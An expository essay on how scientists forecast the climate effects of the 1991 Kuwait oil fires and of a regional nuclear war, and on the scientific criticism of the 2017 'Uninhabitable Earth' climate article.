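The first prominent warning came in November 1990, when King Hussein of Jordan said that carbon dioxide from the wells would speed up global warming (Dallas Morning News, *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday*, 1992). Others worried about soot. On 10 January 1991 *Nature* reported rough calculations by Paul Crutzen, whose work with John Birks had started the research on nuclear winter. He estimated that soot could cover half the Northern Hemisphere within 100 days and cool the ground beneath it by 5 to 10°C.

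### The forecast and its conditions

Sagan explained his reasoning on 30 January in a *Los Angeles Times* article, *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991). Air warmed by the soot would rise and carry the soot with it, a process called self-lofting. Westerly winds would then blow the smoke across Iran, Pakistan and India towards southern China. Rain would remove some of it, but the fires would keep adding more, so smoke might cover all of South Asia and perhaps 20 to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere. A single night below freezing could destroy the Asian rice crop.

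He compared the smoke to the cloud from Tambora, an Indonesian volcano whose eruption in 1815 led to the "year without a summer" and widespread famine. He wrote that Tambora's particles had gone higher, but that about the same amount of sunlight would get through the smoke. He rejected King Hussein's fear, because even burning all the wells would produce too little carbon dioxide to matter.

The forecast was conditional on Iraq igniting all 363 of Kuwait's productive wells. In *Soot clouds over Islam*, a longer version of the article, Sagan and Turco (1991) expected the fires to burn for months, perhaps a year, and wrote of "plausible circumstances" in which the soot would rise many kilometres. Birks told a Baltimore reporter that he expected significant climatic effects only if 300 to 500 pressurised wells burned for several months (Roylance, 1991, *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire*).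 He thought the clouds would be patchy, with freezing temperatures where they lingered. Roylance also wrote that the disruption would be far less serious than a nuclear winter.

Sagan also hedged, writing that "we cannot be certain" of so much cooling. But he called the danger to the food of hundreds of millions of people "likely enough" to affect war plans, then argued in the next paragraph that even remote contingencies deserve attention if they are serious enough. The second argument, which is Szilard's kind of caution, would hold even if famine were improbable. Readers could not tell from the two paragraphs whether Sagan thought famine was likely. He ended by asking whether the world had alternatives to oil, which made it easier for critics to see the forecast as part of a campaign.

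Many experts expected much less. In the mid-January *Los Angeles Times* report *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded*, oil drilling engineer Larry Flak said that at most 1 to 2 million barrels of oil a day would burn in Kuwait. The British Meteorological Office and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory forecast a small effect on global temperature and possibly significant cooling nearby. In *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a 1991 *Science* news item, Livermore's Michael MacCracken compared the worst plausible cloud to a bad day at Los Angeles airport. According to *Consequences of Kuwait's Fires*, a column from the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute, many meteorologists found the gloomier forecasts almost preposterous and thought the fires were like a fire hose sprayed into Niagara Falls.

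### Sagan and Singer on Nightline

Sagan appeared on ABC's *Nightline* on 22 January, the day the first wells burned, opposite S. Fred Singer, who had already criticised nuclear winter in *Nature*. According to the science magazine *Discover* (1992), Sagan said that "the net effects will be very similar" to those of the Tambora eruption. He described the crop failures and starvation of 1816 and said that this "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for a large part of the Northern Hemisphere. Singer said that the smoke would rise only about 3,000 feet (900 metres) and that rain would remove it after three to five days.

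According to later accounts of the broadcast, Sagan said the smoke would rise into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, which begins at about 13 kilometres over Kuwait. He was less definite in a newspaper article a week later, where he wrote that the smoke would stay lower than Tambora's and could not rise high enough to damage the ozone layer. Turco calculated that a significant amount of smoke would reach the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. He expected it to cool the Middle East by an average of up to 5 degrees (presumably Fahrenheit) and to form a layer over the rest of the hemisphere so thin that "you wouldn't ever notice it in the sky".

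Sagan had about two minutes on air. Turco told *Discover* that on television "all the contingencies get dropped out" and the scientist is left with a single prediction. Schneider made the same complaint about soundbites. The short slot explains why Sagan did not describe the model, but it is a weaker excuse for saying "in the cards", which takes no longer to say than "possible" and presents a severe outcome as the expected one.

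### What the aircraft measured

The fires met the conditions that Sagan and Birks had set. More wells burned than either man had required, and some burned through the whole growing season, so neither could say that Iraq had not carried out its threat. Most of the fires began in late February, as the Iraqi army retreated, and firefighters put out the last one on 6 November. Hobbs and Radke, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (*Science*, May 1992), count 610 fires among 749 damaged wells, tanks and refineries. King (1992), in a NASA paper, counts 611 burning wells.

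Hobbs and Radke flew two research aircraft through the smoke between 16 May and 12 June. They estimated that 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning each day, at least twice Flak's maximum. Near the Gulf, the smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight in places, and Bahrain, about 400 kilometres from the fires, had its coldest May in 35 years, about 4°C below normal. But Hobbs and Radke never found smoke above about 6 kilometres, even after it had travelled 1,600 kilometres over two days. They concluded that rain and clouds would have removed it within days, and that its global effects were probably insignificant.

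| | Height of the smoke | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan, on *Nightline* | Into the stratosphere (above 13 km), by later accounts | Failed harvests in South Asia, perhaps across much of the hemisphere |
| Turco | Upper troposphere, just below 13 km | Cooling in the Middle East, thin layer over the hemisphere |
| Richard Small, a Californian atmospheric scientist | Mostly about 3 km | Less severe than Sagan and Turco expected |
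| Singer | About 0.9 km | Smoke gone in three to five days |
| Observed | Mostly about 3 km, never above about 6 km | Strong cooling near the Gulf, insignificant global effects |

Some smoke did travel much further. In *Space View of the 1991 Gulf War Kuwaiti Oil Fires*, Torres, Bhartia and Larko (2014) found from satellite records that the plume sometimes crossed the Sahara to the North Atlantic. Hobbs and Radke accepted that traces might have reached Hawaii and Wyoming, but in amounts too small to affect the climate.

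The Asian monsoon did not fail. Thomas Sullivan of Livermore suspected that the smoke had increased rainfall in some places by giving water droplets something to form on. He had only a simulation of where the smoke went, and told *Discover* that the idea needed more investigation. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June and the arrival of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, made any small, distant effects of the smoke even harder to identify.

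Some reassuring forecasts did badly too. In April the US Environmental Protection Agency said that toxins from the smoke were "not at levels of concern". In August public health experts at a Harvard conference estimated that the air pollution would kill 1,000 Kuwaitis over the following year.

### Why height mattered

Most of the smoke rose to around 3 kilometres, so Singer's figure for height was wrong by a factor of about three and Sagan's by a factor of at least four. The errors had very different consequences because rain can clear smoke at 1 or even 6 kilometres within days or weeks, while smoke in the stratosphere can remain for years and spread around the world.

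For fires that burn steadily, the relationship is simple:

smoke in the air = smoke added per day × average number of days it stays up

Birks expected the fires to add 1 million tonnes of soot in a month, about 33,000 tonnes a day, after which rain would remove soot as fast as the fires produced it. If 1 million tonnes were then in the air, the average particle would stay up for about 30 days. Hobbs and Radke measured 3,400 tonnes a day and said only that the soot stayed up for "days". If it stayed up for five days, the air held about 17,000 tonnes, roughly a sixtieth of what Birks expected, because the fires produced about a tenth as much soot a day and it lasted a sixth as long.

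The smoke stayed low mainly because the fires were too weak to push it through the warm, stable layers of air over the Gulf. Near noon, sunlight heated the smoke at a rate of about 25°C per day, which made it rise further (an effect called self-lofting), but not far. The smoke was also paler than forecasters had assumed. Brine came up with the oil, and salt made up about 30% of the mass of the particles in the combined plume. Some individual plumes were white. The particles also collected water easily, which surprised researchers who had expected oily smoke to repel it.

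### What the fires meant for nuclear winter

Turco told *Discover* that comparisons with nuclear winter "were irrelevant", because the fires produced less than 1% of the smoke that a full nuclear war would. The fires were too small to test the whole nuclear winter forecast. But he had used the same methods to predict the effects of both, so the fires were a fair test of some of his assumptions.

Less of the burning oil became soot than modelers had assumed. In the latest nuclear winter calculations, published in 1990, Turco's group had assumed that on average 6% of burning petroleum becomes soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6% in the combined plumes from the wells. They thought that pools of burning oil were a better comparison for a nuclear war, and two of those gave 1.6% and 2.8%. Petroleum supplied about 34% of the soot in the 1990 calculations, so replacing 6% with the two pool-fire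 values would cut the total by roughly 18 to 25%. That estimate rests on only two fires, and it leaves most of the soot in place.

The evidence on rain was less favourable to Turco's group. Early nuclear winter studies had assumed that half the smoke would wash out immediately, and the group had since lowered that estimate to 10–25%. The Kuwaiti smoke washed out easily, which counts against the lower estimate, though smoke from a burning city would not contain the same brine.

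The colour of the smoke did little to undermine nuclear winter theory. Physicists measure smoke colour by the share of intercepted light that the particles scatter rather than absorb, so a lower number means blacker smoke. The combined Kuwaiti plume had a value of 0.5 to 0.6, while recent nuclear winter models had assumed 0.6 to 0.65 for burning cities. The Kuwaiti smoke was, if anything, slightly blacker than the smoke in those models.

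The Kuwait fires were a poor test of the most important question, how high smoke from a burning city would rise. The well fires were scattered across several oil fields and sent up separate plumes that merged only later. In the firestorms that TTAPS assumed for some cities, a large continuous area would burn at once, and the fuel would include buildings and their contents as well as oil. Hobbs and Radke wrote that the height of smoke in a nuclear war would depend on the heat of the fires and the stability of the air. In Kuwait the fires were weak and the air above them was very stable. They showed that sunlight could not be relied on to lift smoke out of those conditions, but they left open what a firestorm would do. Later researchers got better evidence on that question from large wildfires.

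The fires even supported one part of the theory, since thick smoke did darken and cool the ground beneath it. Sagan pointed out in *Science* in 1991 that the Gulf had experienced a small imitation of nuclear winter under the thickest smoke, and Hobbs and Radke agreed. The forecast was wrong about how much smoke there would be, how high it would rise and how long it would last.

### Sagan's admission and the critics' use of the episode

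Sagan admitted the mistake in his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*. He wrote that it had been "pitch black at noon" over the Persian Gulf and that temperatures there had fallen by 4 to 6°C, but that "not much smoke reached stratospheric altitudes and Asia was spared".

Critics began connecting the forecast with nuclear winter before most of the wells were on fire. In *On predictions of nuclear winter from Kuwaiti oil well fires*, a letter printed in a Texas newspaper on 29 January, Johnston (1991) traced the forecast to Sagan's earlier claim about a war with 100 warheads. He called the talk of worldwide starvation "more sensationalism than science" and correctly expected the serious effects to be limited to Kuwait and its neighbours.

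Journalists extended the question to global warming. In January 1992 *Discover* suggested that many people might now wonder whether to listen to "apocalyptic weathermen" about it, but concluded that they should. That July the *Dallas Morning News* wrote that Sagan had been "burned" by the fires, but that the result did not make nuclear winter or global warming incorrect. It also wrote that Sagan's *Los Angeles Times* article had said the fires could demonstrate the nuclear winter theory, but neither published version of that article mentions nuclear winter.

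Later critics dropped such qualifications. In an article for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, written after the Paris climate agreement of 2015, Singer said the Kuwaiti smoke "rained out after a few days". He called nuclear winter "politics disguised as science" and suggested that by 2100 people might wonder what the fuss over climate change had been about. *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment*, published in the conservative online magazine American Thinker in December 2018, presented the fires as a real-world test of Sagan's model and called one-dimensional climate modelling "a fool's errand".

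Singer had opposed nuclear winter since 1984, so his article is evidence that opponents found the failed forecast useful, but much weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind. The episode is also an odd argument against climate models in general, because British and German teams using more complex simulations of the smoke's spread predicted local cooling and a normal monsoon. *Discover* judged their forecast close to what actually happened.

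## Nuclear winter research since 2007

Nuclear winter research revived in 2007, when Alan Robock of Rutgers University and colleagues, including Toon and Turco of the TTAPS group, modelled a much smaller war than the TTAPS baseline. In their scenario, India and Pakistan each drop 50 Hiroshima-size bombs on the other's cities. The 100 bombs have a combined yield of 1.5 megatons, compared with 5,000 megatons in the TTAPS baseline.

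In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Robock, Oman and colleagues calculated that even a regional nuclear war would cool the Earth and reduce rainfall for years. They started from an estimate that the burning cities would produce 1 to 5 million tonnes of soot. The cooling was milder than in the superpower wars of the 1980s studies, but it lasted longer. They attributed the large effect of so few bombs to the amount of fuel in modern cities and to the strong subtropical sun, which would heat the soot and lift it high into the stratosphere. Sagan's failed forecast for Kuwait had also relied on sunlight to lift smoke.

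Climate modellers largely agree with the nuclear winter warning that millions of tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet. They still disagree about whether burning cities would put that much soot there, which critics were already questioning in 1984.

### One war, three simulations

Michael Mills of the National Center for Atmospheric Research and colleagues including Toon and Robock simulated the war's effects in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), using a newer climate model that included the oceans, sea ice and ozone chemistry. They took the figure of 5 million tonnes of soot from earlier work rather than simulating the fires, and placed the soot about 9 to 13.5 kilometres above India and Pakistan. In the model, sunlight lifted 60 to 70% of it into the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. They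 forecast the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years and the loss of 20 to 50% of the ozone over populated areas. Frosts would shorten growing seasons by up to 40 days, and some effects could last more than two decades.

Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated the explosion and the fire first, and then the effects on the climate. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018) reported that the fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than Mills had assumed, but that most of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter, and significant effects on global temperature lasted no more than five years and were much smaller than in earlier studies.

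They also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at the height Mills had used, and got effects similar to his. Since both groups used versions of the same climate model, the disagreement had to come from the fires.

At Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons design laboratory, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of fuel burned in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. When 1 gram of fuel burned per square centimetre, rain and other processes soon cleared the soot and the global climate did not change. When 16 grams burned per square centimetre, in 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled, by 1 to 1.5°C according to the news site ZME Science.

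| Simulation | Fuel and fire | Soot | Cooling | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues | Dense cities, firestorms assumed | 5 million tonnes, with 60–70% soon in the stratosphere | Coldest surface in 1,000 years | More than 20 years |
| Reisner and colleagues | Suburb, about 1 g/cm², no firestorm | 3.7 million tonnes, very little of it in the stratosphere | Much less than in earlier studies | Up to 5 years |
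| Wagman and colleagues, light fuel | 1 g/cm² | Quickly removed | None globally | None |
| Wagman and colleagues, heavy fuel | 16 g/cm², firestorms | Reaches the stratosphere | 1–1.5°C | About 4 years |

The Livermore simulations therefore resemble the Los Alamos result when there is little fuel to burn. When there is a lot, they resemble Mills's result, except that the effects don't last as long.

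### Fuel and firestorms

The amount of soot depends heavily on how much fuel is in the burned area. If 100 bombs each burned 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and 2.4% of the fuel became soot, a fuel load of 16 grams per square centimetre would mean 208 million tonnes of fuel burned and 5 million tonnes of soot. A fuel load of 1 gram per square centimetre would produce about 0.3 million tonnes of soot.

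More fuel also makes a hotter fire, which can carry the soot higher, especially if separate fires merge into a firestorm. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020), which compares the Mills and Reisner studies, lists the usual criteria for a firestorm, which come from the Second World War. At least 1.3 square kilometres must be burning, with half the buildings on fire at once, at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre and little wind. Even then a firestorm may not form. Nagasaki, unlike Hiroshima, did not have one, probably because of its hills.

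Reisner's group modelled a suburb of Atlanta, Georgia, because they had good data on its buildings and vegetation and, as employees of a weapons laboratory, were reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in a published comment in 2019 that a suburb of Atlanta could not stand in for Karachi or Mumbai. They calculated that the central target area held only 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre, far too little for a firestorm. Toon estimated that the 50 most likely urban targets in India and Pakistan held between 12.6 and 94.5 grams.

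They also objected that the Los Alamos simulation covered only 40 minutes of a fire that might burn for many hours, and that it used dry, stable air, so no storm clouds could form above the flames. When water vapour in a smoke plume condenses, it releases heat that can push the smoke higher.

In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019) answered the complaint about fuel with new simulations. Raising the fuel load from about 1 gram to 72 grams increased the soot only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They defended the short simulation by arguing that paper and other fine fuels burn first and produce most of the soot that could reach high altitudes. They agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research, but said that rain from those clouds might remove more soot than the extra heat lifted.

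They also agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, although their 2018 abstract had used that word for the simulated fires. They argued that a firestorm was unlikely anyway, because images from Google Earth suggested that Indian and Pakistani cities were mostly concrete, and a nuclear blast would turn concrete buildings into rubble that smothers the fire.

The extra simulations were less reassuring than the reply suggested. In the one with 72 grams of fuel, about 1.5 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, which is within Robock's original range of 1 to 5 million tonnes for the whole war. But Reisner and colleagues had assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, and they estimated that this overstated the amount of soot by a factor of 10 to 100.

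Both groups described their fire as a worst case. Mills's group meant a firestorm in a dense city, while Reisner's meant a suburb with no rubble in which everything that burned became soot. Reisner's scenario is a worst case for how much soot a given fire makes, but a poor one for how high the soot rises.

Neither group had measured what a modern South Asian city contains or how it burns. The evidence for a firestorm comes mainly from older cities with a lot of wood, and the evidence against one comes from satellite pictures and an incomplete fire model. At a seminar in November 2019, Reisner said his recent simulations of a 100-kiloton bomb over Los Angeles or Chicago had also failed to produce a firestorm. He asked other scientists to help reduce the uncertainties.

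Given those gaps, the 2018 paper was too confident. Its abstract called significant global cooling from such a war "highly unlikely". A year later, the same group wrote that researchers still had to fill critical gaps "to make any meaningful assessment of the probability of global nuclear winter". Critics had accused TTAPS of claiming more than a simplified model could support, and the same criticism applies to the 2018 paper.

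### How long the soot would stay

Even if researchers agreed about the fires, they could still disagree about how long the cooling would last. Modellers describe the loss of soot with an "e-folding time", the time it takes for the amount of soot to fall to 37% of its starting value. If the e-folding time is τ years, the share left after t years is e<sup>−t/τ</sup>.

Mills's group calculated an e-folding time of 8.7 years for 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, reports that the Livermore climate model gives only 2 to 3 years for the same amount. A decade after the war, about a third of the soot would remain if the e-folding time were 8.7 years, but less than 2% if it were 2.5 years. The National Academies' committee also found that the models give similar figures for how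 much sunlight the soot blocks while it remains there. Each million tonnes, up to about 5 million, reduces sunlight at the surface by about 2.7 watts per square metre.

### What wildfires showed about lofting

The smoke from Kuwait's burning wells had stayed below about 6 kilometres, so scientists had little direct evidence that sunlight could lift smoke into the stratosphere and keep it there. Large wildfires later provided some of that evidence. In 2017, storm clouds above fires in British Columbia carried smoke to about 12 kilometres. In *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere to form a persistent plume*, Yu, Toon and colleagues (2019) used satellites to track the smoke as it rose to 23 kilometres over the next two months. It rose because sunlight heated the soot in it, as nuclear winter researchers had assumed in their models. After the Australian fires of 2019–20,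 one mass of smoke rose to about 35 kilometres.

Singer and others had argued that rain would soon remove the smoke. These fires showed that enough smoke can rise above the rain for sunlight to lift it the rest of the way. They also exposed a weakness in the Los Alamos simulation, which left out the kind of cloud that first lifted the Canadian smoke.

However, some of the observations did not support the warning. Yu's group found that the smoke disappeared sooner than a standard model predicted, because chemical reactions destroyed its organic particles. The wildfires also showed only that lofting happens. They could not show how much soot 100 burning cities would send up, because a burning forest differs from a burning city, especially one that a blast has just flattened.

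### From soot to famine

The largest death tolls in the recent research come from hunger. Rutgers University lists at least nine papers by Robock and his collaborators since 2020 on how the soot would affect crops, fisheries, the oceans, sea ice and the ozone layer. *Global food insecurity and famine*, by Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), has the most alarming figures. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

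The estimate for India and Pakistan assumes a much larger war than the one with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs. Both countries have expanded their arsenals since 2007. Hess cites a 2019 forecast by Toon's group that a war with 250 of their weapons could release 16 to 36 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere. A headline about 2 billion deaths from "a limited nuclear war" can cause the same confusion as Sagan's 100 megatons, because readers may picture a smaller attack than the authors modelled.

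Xia's group started their simulations with soot already in the stratosphere, so their estimates depend on disputed claims about the fires. They used models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many calories each country would have after eating its stored food, assuming that international food trade had stopped. That assumption makes the famine worse than if exporters kept selling, though governments facing years of bad harvests might well keep their grain.

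Farming is also hard to model in these conditions. The National Academies committee warned that researchers cannot simply reverse the findings of studies on gradual warming, because sudden cooling would leave farmers and ecosystems little time to adapt. It found large gaps in what scientists know about the effects on crops, livestock and fisheries. The famine figures are best read as estimates of how many people might starve if this much soot reached the stratosphere and countries stopped trading food.

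Scouras and colleagues found that some climate studies describe no war and begin with a quantity of smoke taken from an earlier paper. A 2026 study in the journal *npj Clean Air* also took its soot figure from earlier work. Such studies can show what a given amount of soot would do, but they add no evidence that a war would produce that much. Counting them as separate confirmations of nuclear winter therefore overstates the support for it.

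### The National Academies report

In its defence bill for 2021, Congress asked the National Academies to review the whole subject except radioactive fallout. The Academies' committee published its report on 25 June 2025. Some members' work required access to classified information about the models that weapons scientists use to estimate smoke.

The committee considered the climate models relatively sound. It was much less sure which weapons countries would use, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Uncertainty accumulates at every step, so a forecast of famine is less certain than a forecast of cooling, which is less certain than a forecast of smoke.

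Some of the committee's criticisms apply to each side in the dispute about India and Pakistan. It wrote that historical urban fires may be poor guides to modern cities, which is a problem for estimates based on Hiroshima or Hamburg. Mills's group had assumed a single height for the smoke, and the committee wanted modellers to test a range. It also complained that most models of rising smoke cannot represent moisture and clouds properly, which was Robock's objection to the Los Alamos work. Many older studies had assumed that countries would use tens of thousands of large warheads or their entire arsenals, but the committee thought they would more likely use about half of what they had.

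The committee set out four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did not say how any of them would affect the climate. It ran no models of its own. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an article in *Arms Control Today*, that the committee also largely avoided saying which existing studies were more credible. It did not rank its recommendations, though it called their number "daunting".

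The committee mainly recommended model intercomparison projects, in which different groups run their models with the same inputs and compare the results. Climate scientists have long used this method to study global warming. The committee also asked for better maps of the fuel in cities, measurements of smoke from urban fires, and fire models that can handle rubble and tall buildings. In an intercomparison, Robock's and Reisner's groups could simulate the same city with the same fuel and find out how much of their disagreement came from the choice of Atlanta.

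### Do the findings follow the employer?

Andrew Ross, a historian at Georgetown University, thinks much of the disagreement comes down to who employs the scientists. In his account, researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that nuclear war would severely damage the climate, while scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore have disputed it. He argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps open the option of striking first. The prospect of nuclear winter undermines that strategy, since even a successful attacker might starve.

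Ross also objects that the laboratory scientists do not collaborate with the civilian researchers, and that they call those researchers "the nuclear winter community" while presenting themselves as objective. He quotes Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist, who told the National Academies committee in 2023 that scientists needed to be "very even handed" because the subject affected national security. Ross replies that a moderate estimate is no more impartial than a severe one. Szilard made much the same complaint about Fermi's idea of being conservative.

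Livermore's simulations are a problem for this argument. Ross names Livermore alongside Los Alamos, but the only recent laboratory study of the climate effects in his notes is Reisner's. Wagman's group worked at Livermore with money from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American nuclear weapons programme, and still found that 100 small bombs could cool the planet for about four years. If employers determined results, the two laboratories should have agreed. Mills's group also chose the height of the soot in its simulations partly to match a simulation of the Hamburg firestorm by Livermore's Joyce Penner.

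A weaker version of Ross's claim still holds. Livermore scientists found a shorter cooling than the civilian studies did, and they did not say which fuel load was more realistic. Affiliation can also influence a study even when no one wants a particular result. Los Alamos scientists avoided modelling a foreign city because of where they worked, and the suburb they chose instead had too little fuel for a firestorm.

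The civilian researchers have commitments too, and Ross acknowledges that neither side was politically neutral. Scouras and colleagues note that a grant to Robock and Toon from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, led to many of the recent papers on food and the oceans. Funding is a reason to examine the assumptions on both sides more closely, but it isn't evidence of how much of Karachi would burn.

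### The United Nations panel

In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on the physical and social effects of nuclear war, from the local to the planetary scale. The panel is due to report in 2027. This will be the UN's first study of the environmental effects since 1988.

China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study, and the United States abstained. Ross cites the vote to dispute Dubey's suggestion that America's rivals take the science less seriously than America does. But supporting a study requires little of a government, as did the Soviet Union's official acceptance of nuclear winter in the 1980s.

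## The Uninhabitable Earth and the case against doomism

The TTAPS scientists took their own results to the public. In July 2017 a journalist, David Wallace-Wells, set off a similar quarrel with "The Uninhabitable Earth", a *New York* magazine cover story about climate change. Michael Mann, then at Pennsylvania State University, became its most prominent critic and has argued against doomism ever since.

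### What the article claimed

Wallace-Wells thought people who worried mainly about rising seas were missing most of the danger. In about 7,000 words, he described deadly heat, failed harvests, the spread of disease, unbreathable air, war, economic collapse and poisoned oceans. Physics Today's *Climate catastrophe article meets red team–blue team stunt* (2017) quotes his central claim that, unless billions of people changed how they lived, "parts of the Earth will likely become close to uninhabitable" as soon as the end of this century.

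Sierra Club's *Fear Factor*, which defends the article, quotes David Wallace-Wells as saying it was "not a series of predictions of what will happen", since that depended on how people responded. He called it "our best understanding" of the planet's future if people took no strong action. Readers could easily take that phrase to mean a best estimate, although much of the article explored the worst case.

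Wallace-Wells (2017) was clearer two days later, in his introduction to the interview transcript *Scientist Michael Mann on 'Low-Probability But Catastrophic' Climate Scenarios*. He explained that he had used the high end of a "business-as-usual" projection from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The projection gave a roughly 5% chance of 8 degrees of warming by 2100.

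That 5% applies only if emissions stay on the business-as-usual path. Suppose the chance of this was 30%, and that 8 degrees was practically impossible otherwise. The overall chance of 8 degrees would then be 1.5%. TTAPS similarly didn't estimate the likelihood of war.

The article quickly became the most-read in the magazine's history, and its print editor soon counted more than 2.5 million readers. Facebook users shared it over 132,000 times in the first days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn State climatologist criticizes terrifying NY Mag climate change story*.

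### The Climate Feedback review

Within days, Climate Feedback, a non-profit group that asks scientists to check popular climate stories, published *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on "The Uninhabitable Earth" gets wrong* (Science Feedback, 2017). Sixteen scientists reviewed the magazine article and gave it a credibility score of −0.7, and Mann added a guest comment. In its first summary, Climate Feedback called the score "low" and reported that a majority of the reviewers had tagged the article as alarmist, imprecise or unclear, and misleading.

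Mann and several reviewers objected to a claim that, according to satellite data, the planet had warmed "more than twice as fast as scientists had thought" since 1998. Scientists had revised one set of satellite measurements, which had shown less warming than the others, and the revision brought it into line with them. Carl Mears, who works at the company that produces the data, said the sentence was true of that data set but lacked context. The new warming trend was about 2.6 times the old one when calculated from January 1998, the start of an unusually hot year, but only 1.6 times when calculated from a year later. Victor Venema of the University of Bonn compared the choice of 1998 to the way sceptics pick a start date to claim that warming has stopped. He thought the revision was good news, if anything, because it reduced uncertainty.

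The passage on permafrost was harder to judge. Wallace-Wells wrote that frozen Arctic soil holds twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, "all of it scheduled to be released", partly as methane, which has 86 times the warming power of carbon dioxide. Charles Koven of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replied that most of the old carbon would come out as carbon dioxide or dissolved in water.

Koven also explained why the number 86 was misleading. It compares equal masses of the two gases, but the relevant comparison is per carbon atom. A molecule of either gas contains one carbon atom, and a carbon dioxide molecule weighs 2.75 times as much as a methane molecule (44 ÷ 16). Methane's effect per carbon atom is therefore about 31 times that of carbon dioxide (86 ÷ 2.75). Koven's central estimate was that permafrost would release about 20 billion tonnes of carbon for each degree of warming,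 roughly what people now emit from fossil fuels in two years. He added that the uncertainty was high and that he could not completely exclude something worse.

Reviewers disagreed about how serious this mistake was. Vasilii Petrenko of the University of Rochester called the passage incorrect. David Archer of the University of Chicago agreed that the figure of 86 was misleading, but pointed out that the article did not quite say that all the carbon would emerge as methane.

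The table gives these two passages and four others, with the changes that Climate Feedback had recorded by 15 July.

| Passage | Objection | Fact or emphasis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites show warming "more than twice as fast" | One data set had caught up with the others | Fact | Reworded, with a note that the real story was less alarming |
| Temperature can shift ten degrees in a decade | Known for Greenland, not for the whole planet | Fact | Now five degrees in 13 years |
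| The Amazon provides 20% of our oxygen | Forests use about as much oxygen as they make | Fact | None listed |
| Permafrost carbon will come out partly as methane | Mostly carbon dioxide, and the 86 misleads | Both | None listed |
| "The end of food" | Some regions would lose and others gain | Emphasis | None listed |
| Heat at two, four and six degrees | No probabilities given | Emphasis | None listed |

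The magazine also corrected a statement that James Hansen had dropped his support for a carbon tax.

Climate Feedback said it was judging only the article's accuracy, not the decision to write about worst cases, but the reviewers found it hard to separate the two. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist in Los Angeles, wrote that the article accurately described some of the most dire consequences of warming but not how likely they were. Alexis Berg of Harvard was sympathetic to the subject and thought scientists concentrate too much on median outcomes. But he wanted the article to say it was about high-end outcomes and to discuss their odds, at least in words. Without that, he found it misleading, or at least confusing, for the public.

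Other reviewers defended parts of the article. Archer thought its overall thrust was neither wrong nor wildly misleading, and called the subheading, which warned of famine and "a sun that cooks us", "well-researched and on target. Unfortunately." Venema welcomed a discussion of outcomes that are unlikely but make up a large part of the total risk, as the 20°C outcome did in the hypothetical forecast of cooling after a war. But he noticed that the inaccuracies tended to exaggerate the danger. Careless mistakes should err in both directions, so this pattern is a better reason for suspicion than the number of mistakes.

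Pierre Friedlingstein of the University of Exeter warned that the article was so easy to prove wrong that people could use it to imply that climate change itself was exaggerated. Some opponents of climate policy did so at once. Physics Today reported that Oren Cass of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, called the article "disconnected from reality" and cited Mann's criticism in support.

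### The replies

Wallace-Wells apologised for the factual errors but defended the tone, according to The Outline's *Climate reporting has too many facts*. On 14 July, *New York* magazine published an annotated edition with his sources and quotations from scientists. In the preface, Wallace-Wells (2017) counted four corrections and adjustments, all of which he called minor. He argued that complacency was a far bigger problem than fatalism. Unlike most people accused of alarmism, he accepted the label, writing that "we should be alarmed."

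He also denied that he had predicted an uninhabitable planet. Mann had written that, according to the article, climate change would make the whole planet "uninhabitable by the end of this century". The prediction in the text covered only parts of the Earth, so Mann's summary overstated it. The title was overstated in the same way, though, and Swain called it hyperbolic because no plausible amount of climate change would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

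On permafrost, Wallace-Wells said he had wanted to show how uncertain the models were, and that none of his warming scenarios depended on a sudden release of methane. This answers the charge that his temperatures were wrong, but it does not make the sentence about methane clearer to readers.

The magazine published extended interviews with climatologists the same week. Mann objected to how the article presented worst cases, but his interview showed that he was open to discussing them. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, he told Wallace-Wells that scientists tend to "understate risk". He also said it was critical to consider "low-probability but catastrophic" outcomes as well as the likely ones.

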